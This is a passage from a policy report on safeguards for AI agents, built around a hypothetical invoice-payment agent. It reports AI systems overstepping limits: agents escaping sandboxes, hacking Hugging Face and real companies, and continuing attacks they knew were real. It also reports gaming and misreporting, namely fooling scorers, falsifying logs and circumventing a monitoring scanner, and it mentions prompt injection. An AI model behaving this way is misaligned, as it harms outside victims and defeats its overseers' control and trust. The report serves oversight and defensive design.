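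For the highest levels, MSD requires technical measures beyond monitoring. It is building software to enforce company policy on agents as they run, and will have it in place before enabling those levels. This requirement is stronger than a longer review because an agent can't be used until the safeguard exists, which gives the people who want the agent a reason to get the safeguard built.

Whatever an agent's level of agency, MSD also requires by default that agents that come with a supplier's software stay within that supplier's own platform. It reasons that suppliers will have tested their agents there, but may not have tested what happens when an agent acts across several platforms.

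Dayos, an enterprise automation company, assigns levels to tasks instead. Before launching an agent for IT support, it scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in a tier that determines how much autonomy the agent has.

About 60% of requests, including password resets, are in Tier 1. The agent proposes an action, the user confirms it or objects, and a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's work every two weeks. Another 30% are in Tier 2, which includes diagnosing failed connections between systems. The agent investigates and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

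In the Dayos scheme, then, controls get stricter as autonomy falls, because requiring approval for an agent's actions reduces its autonomy by definition. Any scheme that responds to danger by adding approvals will have its most tightly controlled work at the lowest autonomy. Safeguards meant to rise with autonomy must instead work when nobody is approving actions, as narrow permissions, activity logs and automatic monitoring do.

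Even with three clear questions, the tiers are hard to tell apart. Dayos puts "access requests" in Tier 1, as fully reversible, and "permission modifications" in Tier 3, but granting somebody access to a folder could count as either. The grant may also not be reversible, since a person who gets access by mistake can copy the files before anyone revokes the access.

The six agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, also grade actions by their stakes, though only briefly. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They do not define either grade. Approval by several agents is a weaker check if they all run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

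These provisions for high stakes are slightly odd in a document that tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies are probably thinking of agents that stray from such tasks, since they ask for mechanisms to stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself.

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, sets its default approvals by type of action. Reading a file needs no approval. Approval to edit a file lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command (a text instruction to the computer) is permanent for that project or command. This seems backwards, since a shell command can edit files and do much else. Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring commands and asking for approval again when one looks suspicious.

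### Levels and safeguards compared

The table lists the safeguards and obligations that each scheme ties to a particular level, tier or grade. A blank cell means the scheme has nothing specific to that level, although the publication may recommend such a safeguard for agents in general.

| Scheme and level | Access and isolation | Approval | Logs and monitoring | Review before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
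| World Economic Forum, baseline | Minimum necessary access | Assigned form of human oversight | Log of all actions, anomaly alerts, identifier | Sandbox or pilot, privacy assessment, audits |
| World Economic Forum, above baseline | | | Real-time analysis by AI | Systemic risk assessment |
| IMDA, human operates | | Every action | | |
| IMDA, human collaborates | | Significant steps | | |
| IMDA, human approves | | Critical steps and failures | | |
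| IMDA, human observes | | None | Possible audit afterwards | |
| Australian Signals Directorate, moderate stakes | | Several agents | | |
| Australian Signals Directorate, high stakes | | Several agents and a person | | |
| NCSC, in the loop | | A person, before the action | | |
| NCSC, on the loop | | | People monitor and can intervene | |
| NCSC, out of the loop | | None | | |
| MSD, lower levels | | | | Light review |
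| MSD, middle levels | | | | AI impact assessment |
| MSD, higher levels | | | | Architecture review, testing where appropriate |
| MSD, highest levels | Software that enforces policy at runtime | | Monitoring, but not on its own | As for higher levels |
| Dayos, Tier 1 | | The user | Audit of a sample every two weeks | |
| Dayos, Tier 2 | | A qualified engineer | | |
| Dayos, Tier 3 | Agent may not act | | | |

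The approval column has the most entries, but IMDA and the NCSC define their categories by who approves what, so in their rows "a person approves every action" describes the level rather than adding a requirement. An organisation that moves its agent from "human approves" to "human observes" loses an approval gate, and neither scheme names a specific safeguard that must replace it. No row includes a duty to insure the agent or hold a licence.

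### Risk, reversibility and sector as triggers

IMDA divides risk factors into those that make a failure more likely and those that make it more harmful, and it puts autonomy in the first group. The other likelihood factors are the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to external systems and reliance on an agent from an outside supplier. The severity factors are how much error the field of use can tolerate, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, and the range and reversibility of the agent's actions. External access is in both groups because it can let attackers in and let data out.

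On this view, autonomy alone is a poor trigger because it is a weak guide to how much harm an agent could do. IMDA compares an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails people outside the organisation. The two could have the same autonomy, but the first can reschedule a meeting it got wrong, while the second can't take back an email.

The technology company Stability Solutions has 26 internal agents that run around the clock, with access to as much company information as possible, and one agent, Howard, that answers outsiders' questions. Howard does much less than the others but has extra safeguards because strangers might manipulate it. Employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them, and its memory contains only selected data. A scheme based purely on autonomy would probably have put the extra safeguards on the internal agents. Those agents may also need more safeguards,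 since they choose what data Howard gets.

Reversibility is also a useful trigger because a firm that can easily undo everything an agent does doesn't need to predict how often the agent will be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility over efficiency. They recommend that firms classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

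Sector is the simplest trigger because it requires almost no assessment. The Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where its clients' wealth came from, but the agents start only when a set workflow calls them, and they make no decisions. The recruitment company X0PA keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection because hiring is a high-impact field. Sector is a crude guide, though, because it puts an agent that books meeting rooms in a hospital in the same category as one that adjusts medication.

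China's guidelines also organise much of their content by field of use. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes them as a top-down approach with 19 priority scenarios, including energy, healthcare, the judiciary, education and banking, and contrasts them with Singapore's bottom-up framework. The policy is partly meant to promote agents, so the list may largely show where the government wants people to use them rather than where it requires more control.

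The main argument against using risk as the trigger is that somebody has to estimate it. The World Economic Forum concedes that setting clear risk criteria and applying them consistently "remains a central challenge". The estimate usually comes from the organisation that wants to deploy the agent. IMDA leaves it to that organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the NCSC refers to the organisation's own risk tolerance. Neither works well when someone else bears the losses, such as a supplier who doesn't get paid. An outsider can check whether a person approves each payment more easily than whether a firm has judged its risks fairly.

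Autonomy may also matter more than its place on IMDA's list suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that greater autonomy amplifies the impact of design flaws and incomplete oversight, so they connect it with severity as well as likelihood. If a supplier's new layout makes the invoice agent misread every bill, an attentive clerk who approves each payment could notice the first time. Without approvals, the error could repeat until the supplier complains, and the loss would be much greater even though the agent's error rate is the same.

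The best trigger therefore seems to depend on the safeguard. How much harm an action could do, and whether it can be undone, should decide which actions need approval and which permissions an agent gets. Autonomy is a better guide to how much automatic monitoring an agent needs and how quickly someone must be able to stop it, because those safeguards replace an attentive person.

The six agencies also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation starts an agent with limited access and independence, extends them as the agent proves reliable, and withdraws them after failures. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Both approaches extend autonomy only after the safeguards are working. A scheme that only lists safeguards for each level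 doesn't specify what evidence should let an agent move up.

### The invoice agent under these schemes

The invoice firm's obligations would differ considerably between schemes. The six-agency guidance might rule out its agent from the start, because an agent that pays out $2,480,000 a month is hard to describe as low-risk, even if most of its payments are small. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes control of a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate. If the firm went ahead anyway, the agencies' advice on high-impact actions would require a person to approve at least the larger payments.

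Singapore's IMDA framework includes making payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, which suggests Setting A, where the clerk approves all 2,000. But its "agent operates, human approves" degree also allows Setting B. The framework is advisory, so the firm can choose either setting and cite it in support.

Small payments fit the Dayos questions poorly because they are low in severity but not fully reversible. Tier 1 requires both low severity and full reversibility, so on a strict reading the 1,600 small payments belong in Tier 2 and need approval, which again means Setting A. The firm could change this result by having its bank hold each small payment for two days. The payment would be reversible during that time because the clerk could cancel it.

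Tier 1 would then replace approval with an audit, which catches much less. A reviewer who checked a random 100 of the 1,600 small payments each month would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the eight errors. Over a year, the audit would give the firm a rough idea of the agent's error rate, but most of the wrong payments would still go out. The two-day hold would help only if something else flagged the errors in time.

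Under the NCSC's advice, the safeguards a firm needs depend largely on how much loss it chooses to accept. If the clerk catches every error in the payments they review, expected losses are $2,400 a month in Setting B and $12,400 in Setting C. A firm willing to lose $5,000 a month could accept Setting B without further safeguards against payment errors, but not Setting C. A firm with the same agent and error rate that was willing to lose $15,000 a month could also accept Setting C, where nobody approves any payment.

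## Permissions and isolation

When a firm stops approving an agent's actions, the damage the agent can do depends largely on what it can reach. Permissions determine which systems it can open, what it can change in them and how much it can spend, while isolation keeps it away from everything else. But in 2026, two leading AI companies found that the isolation around their agents had failed.

### Giving an agent only what it needs

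Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that gives a program or an employee only the access the task requires. IMDA applies it to agents. For example, a coding assistant that already has current documentation for its software may not need to search the whole web. An agent cannot misuse a tool it does not have, whether by mistake or under an attacker's control.

IMDA describes three tiers of access for agents. An agent with access only to a sandbox works in an isolated environment, with tools that cannot affect any other system. This suits jobs like running code or analysing data. An agent with access to internal systems can search or update the organisation's own databases. An agent with access to external systems can also fetch or change data that other organisations hold, so it can leak information to them or disrupt their services.

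External access also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the model may follow as an instruction. Cutting off the invoice agent's internet access doesn't remove this danger, because outsiders write every invoice it reads.

Within each tier, the firm decides whether the agent can only read data or also change it (write access). An agent that can only read supplier records cannot corrupt them, though it can still leak them if it has a way to send them out. IMDA advises against granting write access to sensitive databases unless the task strictly requires it.

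Spending caps and expiring credentials (the keys or tokens that prove what their holder may do) limit an agent further. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority last only for a set time or session, not be transferable, and not exceed that of the person who grants it. For agents that might run unattended for longer than anyone intended, Shavit and colleagues suggest a similar measure in which the agent periodically "times out" until a person reviews and reauthorises it.

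In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies several of these limits to an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the director of human resources issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Salary figures and account numbers stay inside protected hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow.

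Network restrictions limit which computers an agent can contact. The safest default is to block all outgoing connections and then allow the few that the task needs. A sandbox goes further by giving the agent its own files and processes, separate from the machine that hosts them. The invoice firm could use one to test its agent on last month's invoices with a dummy bank. To pay real suppliers, however, the agent needs a connection to a real bank, so an agent that must act outside its sandbox can't be completely isolated.

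IMDA notes that these limits are hard to apply to an agent that operates a computer through its screen and browser, because it can do anything a person could do there. The invoice agent should therefore pay through a connection that accepts only payment requests, rather than through a browser logged in to the bank's website. Many existing permission systems are also designed for a single user with fixed rights, and work poorly for an agent that serves several people or creates other agents.

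### Why a limit outside the model is stronger

The firm could tell its agent in the prompt never to pay more than $1,000, or have the bank refuse larger payments. The instruction is weaker because the model may misread it, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction hidden in an invoice. The bank's software doesn't read the invoice, so no hidden text can change its response. IMDA recommends enforcing such limits in the surrounding system for much the same reason, and adds that different users tend to write different instructions.

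External limits can enforce only what someone has expressed as a rule, and a rule about amounts cannot distinguish a correct $300 payment from a mistaken one. IMDA accepts that a second model may be better at catching risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content. IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

An agent may also find a way around a rule. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send email but not to take a certain action, so it emails a person and persuades them to take it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had deliberately circumvented a scanner checking its actions. OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It paused the model's use within the company.

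Firms should test the limits they place on an agent before relying on them. IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions, such as a payment to an unknown supplier. The tester needs to see the bank refuse the payment, because a model that declines to make it once might behave differently the next time.

### Permission lists for the invoice agent

The invoice firm has so far given its agent the same permissions in settings A, B and C, which is poor practice. If a clerk approves every payment, the agent doesn't need the power to send money. When the firm stops requiring approval, it has to grant that power, so it should narrow the agent's other permissions to compensate.

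| | Setting A: clerk approves every payment | Setting B: clerk approves payments above $1,000 | Setting C: nobody approves payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Invoices, purchase orders, supplier records | As in A | First agent: invoices only. Second agent: purchase orders, supplier records and the first agent's output |
| Write | Draft payments | Draft payments | First agent: invoice details in a fixed format. Second agent: payment requests |
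| Pay | Nothing | Up to $1,000 a payment, to listed suppliers | Up to $20,000 a payment, to listed suppliers, if the amount matches a purchase order |
| Spending caps | None needed | $1,000 a month per supplier and $36,000 a day in total, without approval | $186,000 a day in total |
| Credential | Expires monthly | Expires daily | Expires after each payment run |
| Network | Internal systems | Internal systems and the bank | First agent: none beyond its sandbox and model. Second agent: internal systems and the bank |
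| Blocked | Changing supplier records, sending email, browsing the web | As in A | As in A |

Setting A stays within IMDA's internal tier. Settings B and C need external access, but only to the bank. The $20,000 limit in Setting C is based on the assumption that the firm rarely gets a larger bill, and staff would handle any such payment themselves.

Setting C uses two agents because a single agent that both read strangers' text and controlled the money would be an obvious target. The first agent passes on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, which follows IMDA's advice to have agents exchange data in fixed formats rather than free text. An instruction hidden in an invoice could still make the first agent report a false amount, but the accounting software would reject a payment that didn't match the order.

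In Setting B, the monthly limit per supplier stops the agent from splitting a large bill to avoid approval. It would not affect a supplier that sends three average small bills a month ($900 in total), but suppliers that bill more often would add to the clerk's 400 decisions.

The daily caps are one and a half times an average day's payments, assuming 20 working days a month. They limit the loss from a serious failure, such as an attacker taking control of the agent. In one day, the attacker could send out up to $36,000 in Setting B and $186,000 in Setting C, each 15 times that setting's monthly value of errors that nobody reviews. The caps would not prevent the errors the firm expects every month, because a mistaken payment of $300 or $5,000 fits under them. Lower caps would reduce the possible loss but would also delay legitimate payments on busy days.

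The list of suppliers probably protects the firm more than the caps do. If the bank holds the approved account numbers and the agent cannot change them, a hijacked agent can pay only the firm's real suppliers. Getting an overpayment back from a supplier is usually much easier than recovering money from a thief. But the list won't stop a dishonest supplier, and a person has to update it whenever a supplier joins or changes banks.

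### The break-in at Hugging Face

These permission lists depend on the agent staying within its boundaries. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes "may not be well-suited to effectively bound highly-capable AI agents". They also asked how to test a sandbox with an agent without risking a real escape.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July and that the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

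On 26 August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a detailed account titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a contractor had spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their ability to exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. Their main message board began on the evening of 8 July, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which started on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of their runs ended.

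Many of these agents had been working on tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They looked for ways to fool the software that scored them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this software worked. An earlier report in The Decoder had described an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The agents also tried to falsify records of their activity, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

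Least privilege alone would not have prevented the agents from communicating. They needed only the basic permissions that came with installing software, and the shared service was not designed to keep its users apart. A firm listing an agent's permissions therefore also has to consider who else uses each tool and whether the agent could use it to pass messages.

METR's figures are approximate. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze, and gave much of that work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its data missed some of the communication of the agents it was studying, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. These limits don't cast much doubt on the central finding that isolation failed, since OpenAI had disclosed the break-in.

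### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic started on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day, began notifying the affected organisations on the 27th and published its account on the 30th. In August it found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January, in transcripts its first search had missed. It disclosed that incident in September, after a wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

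An outside company built all four tests. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems | It had tried to end the task and could not |
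| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, took data and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | No, it maintained that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

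Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models didn't have to break out of anything, because the barrier existed only in the prompt. The mistake also went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion.

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, arguing that the models had some reason to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had also misbehaved, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and by taking harmful actions to complete a task. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped its attack by itself, which Anthropic initially found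 encouraging, but it continued in most of the re-runs.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is too high for a firm to rely on the model's good behaviour. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests as intended would have prevented the four incidents.

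Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It found no cases of models breaking out of its own sandboxes to reach outside systems, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. It also describes an incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which testers gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions. A better sandbox would not have helped, because the testers had given it access deliberately.

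Anthropic now asks partners who test its models for hacking ability to block internet access by default, keep credentials outside the sandbox and verify the configuration before every test. They should also check that the task is possible, and give the model explicit boundaries instead of just telling it that it has no internet access. Before testing begins, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. This step partly answers the question Shavit and colleagues raised about how to test sandboxes safely, but a failed escape attempt shows only that one model found no way out in the time it had.

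### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 20 September, another model, a research model, got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again and that its kill switch had failed.

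On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training the most advanced models. On 23 October, the company announced that these models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

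OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes how the company built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one) and to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. They also found new paths to the internet. OpenAI was right to look for these weaknesses, but most firms that deploy agents could not afford a similar search.

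*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. When its staff start using a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that monitoring automatically stops a training job if the model reaches the internet, and that research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

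So sandboxing is OpenAI's main safeguard during research, before anyone relies on the model for everyday work. The invoice agent can't have the same protection, because it must be able to contact a bank.

### What the incidents mean for ordinary deployments

A firm can't conclude from these incidents that its invoice agent is likely to start hacking, because the models had been told to break into computers, they ran without the safeguards in released products, and the tests rewarded persistence. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and calculates that a classifier in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents the company analysed in depth. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, but the test conditions did differ from ordinary use.

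The incidents also don't provide a useful estimate of the risk in ordinary work. The first three involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, but each of those 6 runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work on a hacking task. Processing an invoice is a very different task, so the rate doesn't imply that an agent that handles 24,000 invoices a year would cause about one incident a year.

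But some of the causes could easily occur in an ordinary firm. Anyone can leave a network connection open by mistake, and a small company may take longer to notice than Anthropic did. An invoice agent is not told to attack anything, but a criminal could tell it to through a prompt injection. There is also evidence of similar misbehaviour outside hacking tests. The OpenAI model that circumvented a scanner was in use inside the company, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found excuses to fix prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

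Much of the trouble at both companies came after an agent was unable to complete a task. The invoice agent will also face tasks it cannot complete, such as paying a bill that has no matching order. The firm should let it set such a bill aside unpaid in all three settings. If a clerk then has to sort out these bills, Setting C may drop from Level 5 to Level 4 on the five-role scale, but that seems a small drawback if it gives the agent an acceptable way to stop.

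The firm should also have an outside party enforce at least one important limit. If the firm's network restrictions fail, its bank can still refuse payments that go to unlisted accounts or exceed the daily cap. Anthropic's tests had no such second barrier, so a single configuration mistake exposed real companies.

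## Human approval and shutdown

The bank's limits would allow a $5,000 payment to a genuine supplier that had billed only $500. A person who compared the payment with the invoice would probably notice the error, and an approval gate gives someone the chance to do so before the money goes out. Interruptibility is the ability to stop an agent, and everything it has started, at any time and without further harm. It matters most for errors that nobody caught beforehand.

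Deployed agents still rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues. In that study, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

### Choosing what needs approval

Shavit and colleagues argue that some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions and for high-stakes ones, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that could create legal liability. It also recommends approval for actions that are unusual for the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for any that the user has asked to approve.

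Unusual actions should require human approval because a threshold based on size can miss them. In Setting B, a $900 payment goes out without review even if the supplier normally charges $90. The firm could also send the clerk any payment more than three times the supplier's average, which would add a few approvals.

Effects on third parties are another good reason to require human approval, since outsiders haven't agreed to bear the risk of the agent's mistakes. But approval only covers actions the agent takes. If the agent wrongly sets a bill aside, the clerk has nothing to approve and the supplier goes unpaid, so the firm also needs a list of overdue bills.

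Somebody then has to decide which of the agent's tools fall into each group. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval, and there is evidence against leaving this to a model. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, using only the tools' descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the model's sorting let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered. Referring doubtful cases to a person only reduced this to 11%, because the model was confident in many of its mistakes. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate may be lower in ordinary use. Still, a firm whose agent has half a dozen tools can sort them by hand.

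Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system may have needed less review because its errors were easier to predict. A firm choosing between two agents should therefore compare how much review each needs, as well as their error rates.

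### What the approver sees

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, with a note of the risk, instead of long logs or raw data. For a simple action, the person can just approve or reject. For a complicated plan, it may be better to let them edit it, and for a high-risk action, the firm can require a written reason for the decision. Tencent's CodeBuddy displays plain-language explanations of complex commands. Before it backs up a database, for example, it shows the user where the copy will go and that the original won't change.

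Without such an explanation, people may not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run a set-up script permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. These figures come only from reports of mishandled files, so they don't measure how often careless approval leads to harm.

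If the agent misreads an invoice, its summary will repeat the mistake, and "$5,000 for order 1182, amount matches" will look fine. The clerk needs to see the supplier's original invoice and the purchase order next to the proposed payment, along with the last few amounts the firm paid that supplier.

### When nobody answers

IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default if it can't reach the approver, or if the action is new and has no approval policy. In Setting B, about 20 large payments worth $100,000 would then pile up each working day the clerk was away. The firm should have a second approver, since staff facing a growing backlog will be tempted to switch the gate off.

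The periodic timeouts that Shavit and colleagues suggest stop the agent for review even when nothing seems wrong. In Setting C the agent pays about 100 invoices a day, worth $124,000 in total. An unnoticed fault can affect roughly one day's payments before someone has to look if the timeout is daily, or 500 payments, worth $620,000, if it is weekly.

The reviewer must do some real work, such as checking the suppliers whose totals have changed most since the previous period, or reauthorising the agent becomes a formality. Shavit and colleagues also point out that the benefits have to be weighed against the agent's reduced usefulness, which is a serious drawback for work that must continue overnight.

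### What the clerk's time buys

If each approval takes two minutes, Setting A takes the clerk about 67 hours a month and Setting B about 13. If the clerk catches 90% of the errors in the payments they review, Setting B prevents $9,000 of the $10,000 in large errors. Total losses fall from $12,400 to $3,400, made up of $1,000 in large errors the clerk missed and $2,400 in small ones nobody reviewed.

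Setting A would reduce losses further, to $1,240, but each of the extra 53 hours spent reviewing small payments would save only about $40, compared with about $675 for each of the 13 hours spent on large ones. If an hour of the clerk's time costs the firm more than $40, reviewing the small payments costs more than it saves.

All of this depends on the clerk actually checking. The table shows monthly losses if approval gradually becomes a reflex.

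| Share of reviewed errors caught | Losses in Setting A | Losses in Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,240 | $3,400 |
| 60% | $4,960 | $6,400 |
| 40% | $7,440 | $8,400 |
| None | $12,400 | $12,400 |

In the last row the firm loses as much as in Setting C, and is also paying for the clerk's time.

Each row assumes that the clerk is equally careful in both settings, which is unlikely when Setting A involves five times as many decisions. If the clerk caught 90% of errors in Setting B but less than about 73% in Setting A, the firm would lose more money by reviewing every payment than by reviewing only the large ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the safest number of requests may be well below the maximum. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, so it gives the firm a reason to expect attention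 to drop but no estimate of how much.

### How often people approve the wrong thing

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a 90% catch rate is optimistic. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

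Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and a real user might well welcome the call. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The 12 approvals for permanently deleting an old work timesheet are harder to defend, since nobody had asked the assistant to delete it.

A second group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. This turned out to be a weaker safeguard than the first group's. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions (67%) they were asked about. They saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 in the first group, so fewer interruptions did not make them stricter. This doesn't rule out approval fatigue, because 18 prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone.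 The comparison between the groups is also less reliable than the figures for each, because Yan added some people to the second group after random assignment had ended.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, yet participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking approvers whether they are sure is therefore a weak test of whether they have missed a defect.

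Programming expertise helped more than familiarity with agents. Advanced programmers dealt with 57% of the hidden defects and beginners with 17%, while people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. IMDA similarly recommends that approvers have the knowledge to judge the agent's work. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

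At this study's catch rate of about 40%, Setting B would lose $8,400 a month. The clerk may do better, since comparing two amounts is easier than finding a flaw in code. But the clerk may also do worse, because they see only one error in 200 payments and have little to keep them alert, while participants in both experiments met problems far more often. Neither study can provide the clerk's catch rate, so the firm should measure it.

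### Checking the approver

IMDA recommends tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to decide. A low override rate or very quick decisions may be a sign of rubber-stamping. IMDA also suggests looking for approvers whose patterns differ sharply from their colleagues', and training approvers in the agent's typical failures.

The override rate is more informative in Setting A than in Setting B. In Setting A, a clerk who catches 90% of errors would refuse about nine payments a month, so a month without a refusal would be alarming. In Setting B, the same clerk would refuse fewer than two a month, and none in about one month in six. Over a year in Setting B, a clerk with a 90% catch rate would refuse about 22 large payments and one with a 60% catch rate about 14, so a count of 18 would be consistent with either. The override rate can reveal that a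 clerk has stopped checking altogether, but it is poor at detecting one who checks half-heartedly.

The override rate can also make a bad approver look vigilant. In Yan's study, the people who approved each action individually also blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required. A clerk who did the same in Setting B would delay more than 20 correct payments a month, and those mistakes would raise the clerk's override rate.

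Some experimental evidence supports measuring response time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time it took to fix the defect. At the invoice firm, the measure would at least catch extreme cases, such as a clerk who gets through 400 approvals in two hours, spending 18 seconds on each.

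Shavit and colleagues raise the possibility of minimum review times, but a clerk can meet a minimum by leaving the window open without reviewing anything. Measuring clicks and typing wouldn't solve this. In the coding study, people who dealt with the defects spent more of their time not typing (62%) than those who missed them (43%), perhaps because they were reading.

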